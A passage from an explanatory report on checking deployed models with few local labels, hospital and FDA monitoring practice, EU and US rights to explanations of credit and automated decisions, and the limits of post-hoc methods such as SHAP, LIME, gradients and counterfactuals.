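They also measured how many labels a trained model needed to overtake Jev, which had no labels for these tasks. DeBERTa needed 100 to 250 labels for hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 for sorting requests to a home assistant into 64 types. On another collection of requests, with 150 types, it did not clearly overtake Jev even with all 14,939 training examples. A larger open model, Qwen3.5-4B, overtook Jev with at most 100 labels on two collections and at most 2,500 on all five. Its lead on the collection with 150 types was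 tiny, and it disappeared when the same limited labels also had to be used to choose the model's settings.

Resampling changes how common each answer is but not what the texts for each answer look like. Iqbal and colleagues point out that both often change in real deployments, and call their results "an optimistic case for prior correction". None of the five collections was medical, and the correct answer was always among the options in the main tests.

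### Estimating accuracy from a few labels

A hospital can make a small number of local labels more informative by combining them with predictions for many unlabelled cases. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. To estimate a model's error rate, the hospital needs a second source of predictions about which answers are wrong, such as disagreement with another model. The estimate is

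error rate = average predicted error on unlabelled cases + average of (true error − predicted error) on labelled cases

Suppose two models disagree on 12% of 10,000 unlabelled scans. Radiologists label another 200 scans, chosen at random from the same period. The models disagree on 20 of these (10%), but the first model is wrong on 28 (14%). Disagreement understates the first model's error rate by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate of that rate is 12% + 4%, or 16%.

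If 18 of the disagreements are among the 28 real errors, the 95% margin is about 3.4 percentage points either side. The 200 labels alone would give a margin of 4.8 points, and reaching 3.4 without the combined estimate would take about 400 labels. The gain depends on how well disagreement predicts errors. If the two were unrelated, the combined estimate would be less precise than the labels alone. The labelled scans must be a random sample of the cases of interest, or the correction will have selection bias.

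Repeated checks need a further adjustment because each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If a hospital tests its model every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the weekly results are independent. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops a test for continuous use that limits the chance of false alarms. The alarm is triggered by evidence that the running error rate exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance, so harmless changes should not set it off.

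### Retraining on recent cases

If a model no longer ranks local cases well, the remaining option is to retrain it. The developer must decide how far back the training data should go, since older cases may be out of date and there may be too few recent ones.

In *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning*, Baby, Han and colleagues (2025) maintain several models that began training at different times, rather than choosing a single period of training data. They give more weight to the models that have been accurate on recent labelled cases. If the data change abruptly and then stay stable, at least one model will have trained on a quarter or more of the data since the change. The number of models grows only with the logarithm of the number of batches. The method improved accuracy on several collections of images and text.

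It assumes that all the correct labels arrive after each batch of predictions and that most batches resemble the one before. The first assumption might hold for a model that predicts tomorrow's hospital admissions, but not for one that predicts whether a two-year loan will be repaid.

### Outcomes after staff act on alerts

Local labels become harder to interpret once staff start acting on a model's predictions. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients who each have a 40% chance of deteriorating without treatment. While the alerts are hidden from staff, 40 of these patients deteriorate. Once staff respond with a treatment that prevents half of these cases, only 20 do. The share of correct alarms appears to fall from 40% to 20%, although the model is as accurate as before and its alerts now help staff prevent harm.

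Recalibrating on these outcomes could undo the benefit. The model would estimate similar patients' risk at 20%, and if the alert threshold were 30%, staff would no longer receive alerts about them. Without the treatment, the number who deteriorate would return to 40 in every 100.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is if staff examine flagged patients more closely, as they did with the delirium model at Mount Sinai. A hospital may not know which effect is larger.

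It helps to record who received an alert and what staff did about it, but comparing treated and untreated patients can mislead because sicker patients usually get more treatment. A hospital could make a fairer comparison by withholding alerts at random from some patients near the threshold, or by introducing the model to wards in random order. Withholding alerts raises the same ethical objection as random testing, since some patients might miss a useful treatment.

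### How many hospitals test their models

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. Of those hospitals, 82% evaluated the accuracy of their models, 74% checked for bias and 79% evaluated or monitored models after introducing them, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

Fewer hospitals test most of the models they use. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that 70.7% evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models in 2024, up from 62.6% in 2023. The share that assessed bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. The study also found that 58.1% monitored models after introducing them, presumably by a similarly strict standard. According to MedTech Dive, a study of the 2023 survey found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had used their own data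 to check accuracy and 44% had used it to check bias.

Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from a check on 50 patients to continuous monitoring. Testing also achieves little if nobody can act on a bad result. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, head of the healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI, urges hospitals to decide before buying a device how they will detect failures and who may take it offline.

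### What the FDA asks for

Final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), lets manufacturers of AI medical devices seek approval for a plan of future changes along with the device itself. The plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. For example, it might allow yearly retraining on new scans if the updated model passes a specified test. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission, but the plan covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw.

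The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties. Broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

The FDA has so far mostly asked questions about monitoring. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that tests on past data cannot predict how a device will behave as patients and clinical practice change. It asks how hospitals and manufacturers detect declining performance and what should prompt a closer investigation, but it proposes no new rules. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, also covers monitoring without setting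 policy. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards.

That exchange would depend on monitoring methods that the FDA is still developing. On December 3, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help design the method, but gave no timetable.

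## What laws and decision-makers need from an explanation

Monitoring and retesting can show how often a model is wrong, but not why it rated a particular loan applicant a bad risk. An explanation might show why, but people want explanations for different reasons, and one that helps a software developer can be useless to an applicant who was refused a loan.

### Purposes of an explanation

A developer looking for errors needs to know which features the model relies on across many cases. The explanation can be highly technical, as long as it is accurate. It succeeds if it exposes a fault, such as a pneumonia model's reliance on the mark left by a portable X-ray machine.

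A professional deciding whether to rely on a prediction needs help telling the model's correct predictions from its mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer for 90 patients in 100. A doctor who always follows it will also be right 90 times. If an explanation leads her to overrule six of the ten wrong answers and only two of the 90 right ones, she will be right 94 times. An explanation that only makes every answer more convincing will leave her at 90. A well-calibrated probability, or a warning that the model does badly on blurred images, might help her as much as an account of how the model reached its answer.

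Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know which facts about them affected it, so that they can spot a mistake or an unlawful ground. If they want a different outcome next time, they also need to know what they can change. Learning that their age counted against them may give them grounds for a complaint, but it won't help them with the next application because they can't change their age.

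An auditor checking for unlawful discrimination needs data on many people. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use sex as an input but penalises part-time work. The lender might accurately tell all refused applicants that their type of employment counted against them. The auditor would still have to compare how the model treats men and women in similar financial positions to find out whether it puts women at an unjustified disadvantage. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that no single explanation can suit developers, auditors and customers.

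### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

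Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 doesn't apply unless the employee follows the recommendation without considering it. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

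In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found the opposite.

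An expert appointed by the Viennese court had recommended that the agency disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, but a model's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. For a credit score, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

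A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling prevents Austria from applying a law that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

### Article 86 and the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment. Patients generally can't rely on Article 86 for diagnostic models, because these usually count as high-risk as medical devices, which come under a different annex.

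It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, but it didn't postpone Article 86, which, read literally, is already in force. However, Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are postponed. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities are not exempt and must comply by August 2030.

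The postponement clearly covers Article 13, which requires developers to give organisations using a system the information they need to interpret its output. Until December 2027, a bank that buys a scoring model can't rely on Article 13 to get this information from the developer. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) distinguishes this duty to organisations from the Article 86 duty to the people affected.

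For consumer loans, the uncertainty about Article 86 may not matter much. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski argues that Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive does. A borrower can request a clear explanation of a credit assessment, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask for a review. Member states had to apply these rules through national law from November 20, 2026. The rights apply whenever an assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so they also apply when a bank employee considers an automated recommendation before refusing a loan.

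### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. This requirement is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal must include the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

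The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered. A lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

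The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars about refusal notices that the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025, including one specifically on complex algorithms. NCLC, an American consumer-law organisation, notes that the CFPB didn't question the guidance's content or conclusions in its withdrawal notice. Lenders therefore have less official advice, but Regulation B still contains no exception for models that are hard to explain.

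The rules that matter to auditors have changed more. On July 21, 2026, Regulation B stopped recognising disparate impact, in which a neutral rule unjustifiably disadvantages a protected group without any intent to discriminate. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts might not accept the CFPB's interpretation of the law. Opponents are challenging the change in court, but Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask for a preliminary injunction to suspend it. In July 2026, the EU made bias audits easier by allowing organisations that use AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

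### One refused loan under both sets of rules

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants by adding up points for four factors and requires at least 215. A woman applies and gets 170. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above 215, which is one method that the US commentary accepts.

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
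|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments, 45% of income | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| One recent missed payment | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Three years of credit history | 35 | 45 | 10 |
| Income | 70 | 65 | none |

In the United States, the lender could send her a notice with three reasons: debt relative to income, recent missed payments and length of credit history. The lender would not have to state the 45% figure, the points or what would have led to approval. If it had also used a credit score from an outside agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require it to disclose that score and the main factors that lowered it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* states that this disclosure doesn't replace the lender's own reasons.

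In the EU, the lender would have to explain which of her data it used and how they affected the decision. Suppose debt payments of 30% of income earn 65 points instead of 20. The lender could tell her that it would have approved the loan if her debt payments had been 30% of her income, because her total would have been exactly 215. The CJEU has suggested this kind of explanation, but a national court would decide whether it was enough in her case. She would have rights under both the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive if a computer made the decision alone, and the directive would still apply if an employee really made it with the help of the score.

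The difference matters if she wants to know what to do next. Without the missed payment, she would have had, say, 75 points for that factor and a total of 200, and would still have been refused. The American notice correctly lists the missed payment as a reason, but she could spend months improving her payment record and be refused again. She learns from the European explanation that reducing her debts would be enough. She can also request the data behind the 45% figure, and might find that it includes a loan she has already repaid.

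Both explanations are easy to produce here because the lender adds up points. With a neural network, the lender would need a separate method to identify the main factors, and the explanation would be only as reliable as that method.

### Explanation and justification

Górski doubts that technical details would help the borrower even if they were accurate. We expect a judge to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not to describe which neurons fired during the trial. A judge who relies on an expert also has to do more than report the expert's conclusion. Górski argues that a bank should likewise justify its decision with relevant facts, legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the outcome.

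A justification of this kind would be easier to understand and challenge, but it might conceal the real reason for a refusal. If a model refused someone mainly because of their postcode, an employee could probably find something else in the file to justify the refusal. The CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and Regulation B requires the stated reasons to describe the factors actually considered. So a lender would need to know what influenced the model before it could write an honest justification.

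### Experiments with decision-makers

The law treats an explanation as something owed to the person affected, but hospitals often hope explanations will also help staff make better decisions. Many experiments instead measure whether people trust a model more or follow it more often, which does not show that their decisions have improved.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in *JAMA* with 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants judged the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

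Participants' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Predictions from the standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when shown with heatmaps. Predictions from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps, even though those heatmaps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The 95% interval for the benefit of heatmaps with the biased models was −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have helped modestly, but they didn't prevent most of the loss in accuracy.

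Heatmaps helped people find defects in two experiments that Julian Senoner and colleagues published in 2024. Compared with showing predictions alone, adding heatmaps raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 7.7 percentage points among 48 factory workers looking for faulty products and by 4.7 points among 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. In these tasks, a heatmap can direct someone to a defect they can then check themselves. It is less useful when the diagnosis depends on weighing evidence from the whole image and the patient's history.

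Explanations can also raise accuracy by making people follow a good model more often. Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) showed 220 doctors AI advice on chest X-rays with one of two kinds of explanation. When the advice was correct, doctors were right 92.8% of the time if the explanation highlighted part of the image and 85.3% if it showed similar past cases. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, so doctors who saw the highlighting were no better at noticing the model's mistakes. If the model were right nine times in ten, doctors would be right about 86% of the time with highlighting and 79% with similar cases.

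A common measure of agreement is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

In a 2025 experiment, 63 physicians and surgeons planned blood orders before operations with recommendations from a model. The weight they gave a recommendation is how far they moved toward it, as a fraction of the gap between it and their first plan. For example, a surgeon who first plans to order two units, sees a recommendation of four and settles on three gives it a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.50 when the doctors saw only the recommendation, 0.61 when they also saw a chart of each input's contribution, and 0.73 when a written clinical explanation accompanied the chart. Their reported trust rose in the same order. These measures don't show whether the doctors ordered better amounts of blood.

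Another study from 2025 measured how accurately sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but the further improvement was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them.

Reviews of experiments suggest that explanations affect trust more reliably than they affect decisions. Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analysed 106 experiments on decisions and other tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations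 made no significant difference to that gap. The experiments covered very different tasks, so this average doesn't contradict the gains that Senoner and colleagues found.

### Outcome trials as an alternative

If explanations don't reliably improve decisions, a hospital might do better to ask whether a model improves patients' health. Medicine has long accepted this kind of evidence. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but its main mechanism was unknown until 1971, and doctors still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI should likewise be judged on its accuracy and reliability. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 for thorough validation because current explanation methods could not justify individual decisions.

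Trials have since provided some of this evidence. A Taiwanese trial published in 2024 randomly assigned the doctors of nearly 16,000 patients to receive or not receive alerts when an ECG model predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. In Sweden, a trial of more than 100,000 women compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual reading by two radiologists. In results published in 2026, the AI group had 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds and the other group had 1.76, which met the trial's test for AI being no worse. The Swedish software also marked suspicious areas for radiologists to check, but the case for using it rests on the women's outcomes.

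For a doctor choosing a tool, such trials are stronger evidence than a convincing explanation. They also measure the combined effect of the model and the people using it. A hospital could test an explanation the same way, by showing it to a random half of its doctors and comparing patient outcomes between the two groups.

But a trial shows only how a model performs under the conditions tested. A drug has the same chemical composition in every hospital, but a model may receive images from a different scanner or change with a software update. The mammogram models, for example, did well on American images but poorly in three other countries. Knowing what a model relies on could help a hospital predict which changes will affect the model's performance, though the hospital would still have to test it locally.

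A trial also gives an individual no grounds for appeal. Patients can usually refuse a treatment, and their doctors are trying to help them, but a lender or a court can act against a person's interests without their consent. If a trial showed that a scoring model reduced defaults and approved more loans overall, the bank would have good reason to adopt the model. That result would not help a woman whose file still contains a loan she has repaid, because she needs to know that this debt counted against her.

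## Explaining a trained model after the fact

A lender that wants to know why a neural network gave a loan applicant a bad score usually needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. The method doesn't change the model, so accuracy doesn't suffer. Most methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. Others look for a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision.

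### Gradients and local approximations

The gradient of a model's output for a particular case is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. The computer finds the slopes with the same calculus it uses in training, but for the inputs instead of the parameters. A gradient map colours each pixel of an image by the size of its slope.

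Slopes can miss the input that mattered most. Suppose a lender's model deducts one point for every percentage point by which debt payments exceed 20% of income, up to a maximum of 20 points. An applicant at 45% has lost 20 points because of her debts. The slope there is zero, however, because slightly higher or lower debts would leave her score unchanged. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline case b to the real case x:

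attribution of input j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average slope for input j between b and x

With a baseline of 20%, the slope is −1 for the first 20 of the 25 percentage points and 0 for the last 5, so it averages −0.8. Multiplying that average by 25 gives the correct −20 points. With a baseline of 40%, the attribution would be zero, so the attribution depends on the choice of baseline, which the applicant may never hear about.

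LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which dates from 2016, needs only the model's outputs. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The fit minimises

π(z₁) × [f(z₁) − g(z₁)]² + … + π(zₙ) × [f(zₙ) − g(zₙ)]² + a penalty for large weights

where z₁ to zₙ are the copies, f is the model and g is the weighted sum. The factor π makes copies close to the original count for more. The weights in g are the explanation. Here the user must choose how much the copies may differ from the original. In the debt example, copies with debts between 43% and 47% would give debt a weight of zero, while copies between 25% and 65% would give it a negative one.

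### Shapley values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, adapts a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in a set S have the applicant's values and the other inputs take values from other people in the data. The attribution of input j is

Φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j added) − v(S)]

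where d is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. In other words, if we reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time in random order, Φⱼ is the average change in the output at the moment we reveal j. The attributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction, a property called completeness. With 30 inputs there are over a billion sets, so software often estimates the sum from a sample.

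SHAP can give opposite answers for two models that make the same predictions. Suppose nearly all of a lender's applicants receive a bonus worth a tenth of their salary. Model A predicts default from salary alone and model B from bonus alone. The average predicted risk is 10%, and both models give a woman with low pay a risk of 25%. For model A, revealing her salary raises the output from 10% to 25%, whether or not we have already revealed her bonus:

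Φ(salary) = ½ × (25 − 10) + ½ × (25 − 10) = 15 points

Φ(bonus) = ½ × (10 − 10) + ½ × (25 − 25) = 0 points

For model B, bonus gets 15 points and salary gets none. Each explanation is accurate for its model, but the main reason for refusing the woman depends on which of two equally good models the lender happened to train.

A second version of SHAP fills in the missing inputs using only people whose known inputs resemble the applicant's. Someone with her salary almost certainly has her bonus, so each input gets about 7.5 points under either model. This version therefore gives half the credit to an input the model ignores. Its attributions also differ between the two models when the inputs are less closely related. If knowing only the ignored input moved the expected output 80% of the way to the model's actual output, the attributions would be 9 points for salary and 6 for bonus under model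 A, and the reverse under model B.

A weakness of the standard version of SHAP is that it runs the model on combinations of inputs that hardly exist, such as one person's low salary with another's large bonus. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) gives an example in which changing the model's outputs for impossible combinations alters the SHAP values while every real prediction stays the same. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited a similar weakness to build deliberately biased models whose explanations looked harmless.

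### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as the lower debt payments that would have led to approval in the earlier example. Ideally, the method finds the smallest such change v:

minimise the size of v, subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

If the search finds the smallest change that would reverse the decision, the applicant also learns that no smaller change would have been enough. But Günther and colleagues note that practical algorithms look only for some nearby case with a different decision, so they can't guarantee that the change they find is the smallest. Which change is smallest also depends on how the lender weighs a year of credit history against a percentage point of debt. The change may also be impossible for the applicant to make. Under model A, the woman would need a higher salary, and a higher bonus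 would make no difference.

### What one explanation reveals about a model

Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation adds to what someone already knows. They start with a set F of models that the real one could be, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. The applicant's prediction rules out every model that would have given her a different one, leaving a smaller set, F_predict. The explanation then rules out the models that would have produced a different explanation, leaving F_explain. An explanation is informative if

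Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

where Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of models can match random labels:

Rₙ(F) = average of the maximum over f in F of (1/n) × [σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are random cases, and each label σ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the models left in the set can still match any labels, knowing that the real model is one of them does not help predict its decisions about other people.

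The gradient is highly informative for models that are simple weighted sums, because the gradient and one prediction together determine the whole model. For differentiable functions in general, it provides no information about the rest of the model, because someone could change any model in a tiny region around the applicant until its slopes matched the explanation, and leave it unchanged everywhere else. Even adding tiny, steep wiggles to a weighted sum is enough to make the gradient uninformative. Counterfactuals are also uninformative for differentiable functions.

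Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it uses the model's outputs across the whole population. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on her own prediction, the overall average and the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with her. Such a tree can produce the outputs needed for her SHAP values and still fit any labels on a random sample of other people.

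Limits on the model can make explanations informative again. For gradients to be informative, the model's slopes must be limited in size and not change too quickly. Suppose an applicant's score falls by 1.5 points for each extra percentage point of debt, and this slope changes by at most 0.1 per percentage point. Cutting her debt by 10 percentage points would then raise her score by 15 points, give or take 5 (0.1 × 10²/2). Without a limit on how quickly the slope changes, knowing her slope would not narrow the range of possible results. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, given enough sample cases, and counterfactuals are informative if the output can't change too steeply.

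A developer can also keep a complex model and explain its behavior across a whole region of inputs. For example, they could guarantee that the slopes vary by no more than a stated amount for everyone with debts between 35% and 55% of income. Somebody would have to verify this guarantee, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether such additions would make the methods fit for audits.

The definition of "informative" covers any reduction in complexity, however small, but it excludes a fact about a single case, because a random sample will almost never include that exact case. An applicant who learns that debts of 30% would have led to approval has still learned something true and useful, even if it reveals nothing about how the model treats anyone else. The negative results also assume that the model could be any function in a very broad class, whereas trained networks may be smoother than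 that. So the theorems seem to be a bigger problem for an auditor, who needs to know how a model behaves in general, than for the applicant. Günther and colleagues nevertheless doubt that current methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

### Questions that attributions cannot answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies narrower questions about a model's behaviour near one case, such as whether raising or lowering an input would improve the outcome, or whether the model reacts to something that should not affect its output, like a watermark on an X-ray. The paper treats an attribution as a diagnostic test for the answer, with a sensitivity and a specificity.

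Their main theorem covers SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method that satisfies completeness and a second condition, linearity. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. For models about as flexible as a neural network, any test that uses such attributions has

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

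in the worst case. Guessing does equally well. Someone who answers "yes" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%.

If a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's attribution to equal the person's prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose predicted risk depends only on age, falls steadily as people get older and averages 10%. An applicant whose predicted risk is exactly 10% gets an attribution of zero for age, even though her predicted risk falls every year. Someone with a predicted risk of 15% gets 5 points, and would get the same 5 points from a model in which risk rose with age, if the prediction and the average were the same. The average depends on people much older or younger than the applicant, so the attribution may not show how predicted risk changes around her age.

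Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test was perhaps too strict, because it tested single pixels and people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap.

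The same study proves that the gradient can be used to tell reliably whether a sufficiently small change in an input would noticeably alter the output. The gradient can still be uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense, because their definition concerns the model's behaviour on other cases.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the output can't change by more than L for each unit of the input. If it reacts by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, the region where it reacts must be at least about 2ε/L wide. The chance that at least one of n random trials lands there is therefore at least

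1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each trial has a 40% chance of detecting that the model uses an input, and five trials have a 92% chance. There are no false alarms, because the output never changes if the model doesn't use the input. But the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs tested together. Testing ten pixels together with a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 trials.

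### Rankings that change with retraining

The example of salary and bonus illustrates a general result that Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads published in *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026). They consider three properties people might want in a ranking of inputs by importance. A faithful ranking matches the model's own attributions. A stable ranking stays the same when the developer retrains the model. A complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties. They prove that no ranking can have all three properties when retraining can reverse the attributions of two correlated inputs.

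The proof has two cases, because a complete ranking must put either salary or bonus first. If a stable ranking puts salary first, it must also do so for model B, whose attributions put bonus first, so it is not faithful to model B. If it puts bonus first, it is not faithful to model A for the same reason. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

They also explain why such pairs of models should be common. If two inputs are interchangeable in the data, swapping them inside a trained model produces another model with exactly the same accuracy but with the two inputs' attributions swapped. Real inputs are only roughly interchangeable, so how often rankings change in practice has to be measured.

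The team trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, varying only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if the order of any correlated pair of inputs changed in more than 10% of the models. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 inputs. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places in 48% of comparisons. On these data, 87% of all pairs were unstable with neural networks, compared with 37% with XGBoost.

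Correlation alone doesn't cause instability. A set of LendingClub loans had three groups of correlated inputs but no unstable pairs, because one input in each pair was clearly more important.

The 68% figure is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair, not the share of explanations that are wrong. Caraker and colleagues consider it conservative because 20 models can miss some instability. But chance can also push a fairly stable pair over the 10% threshold. A pair that swaps in 5% of models overall has about an 8% chance of exceeding the threshold in a sample of 20, and a dataset may contain hundreds of pairs.

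In a simulation of a lender, the team trained 25 models on 10,000 applications that included five correlated kinds of income. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. That reason most often switched between salary and bonus.

The proposed cure, DASH, averages each input's attribution φ over M separately trained models:

average attribution of j = (1/M) × [φⱼ(f₁) + … + φⱼ(f_M)]

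Random differences between models shrink as the number of models grows. The number needed is about 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the true difference in importance between two inputs and σ is how much the measured difference varies from model to model. If σ is four times Δ, 44 models are needed. If the inputs are equally important, Δ is zero and no number is enough, so DASH reports a tie. On simulated data, 25 models reduced the rate of swaps below 1%. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, the rate was still 30% with 25 models and fell to zero with 50, but the team had trained only 50 models, so every comparison presumably used the same ones.

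For a refused applicant, a more serious problem than the extra training and the ties is that averaging describes a collection of equally good models, known as a Rashomon set, instead of the one that scored her. The average over models A and B gives salary and bonus 7.5 points each, but if the lender used model A, her bonus played no part in the decision. Caraker and colleagues suggest that the averaged ranking would be a defensible basis for American refusal notices, but those notices must describe factors the lender actually considered. The average makes more sense for a researcher who wants to know which measurements predict cancer, because that question is not about any particular model.

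### Errors that explanations have exposed

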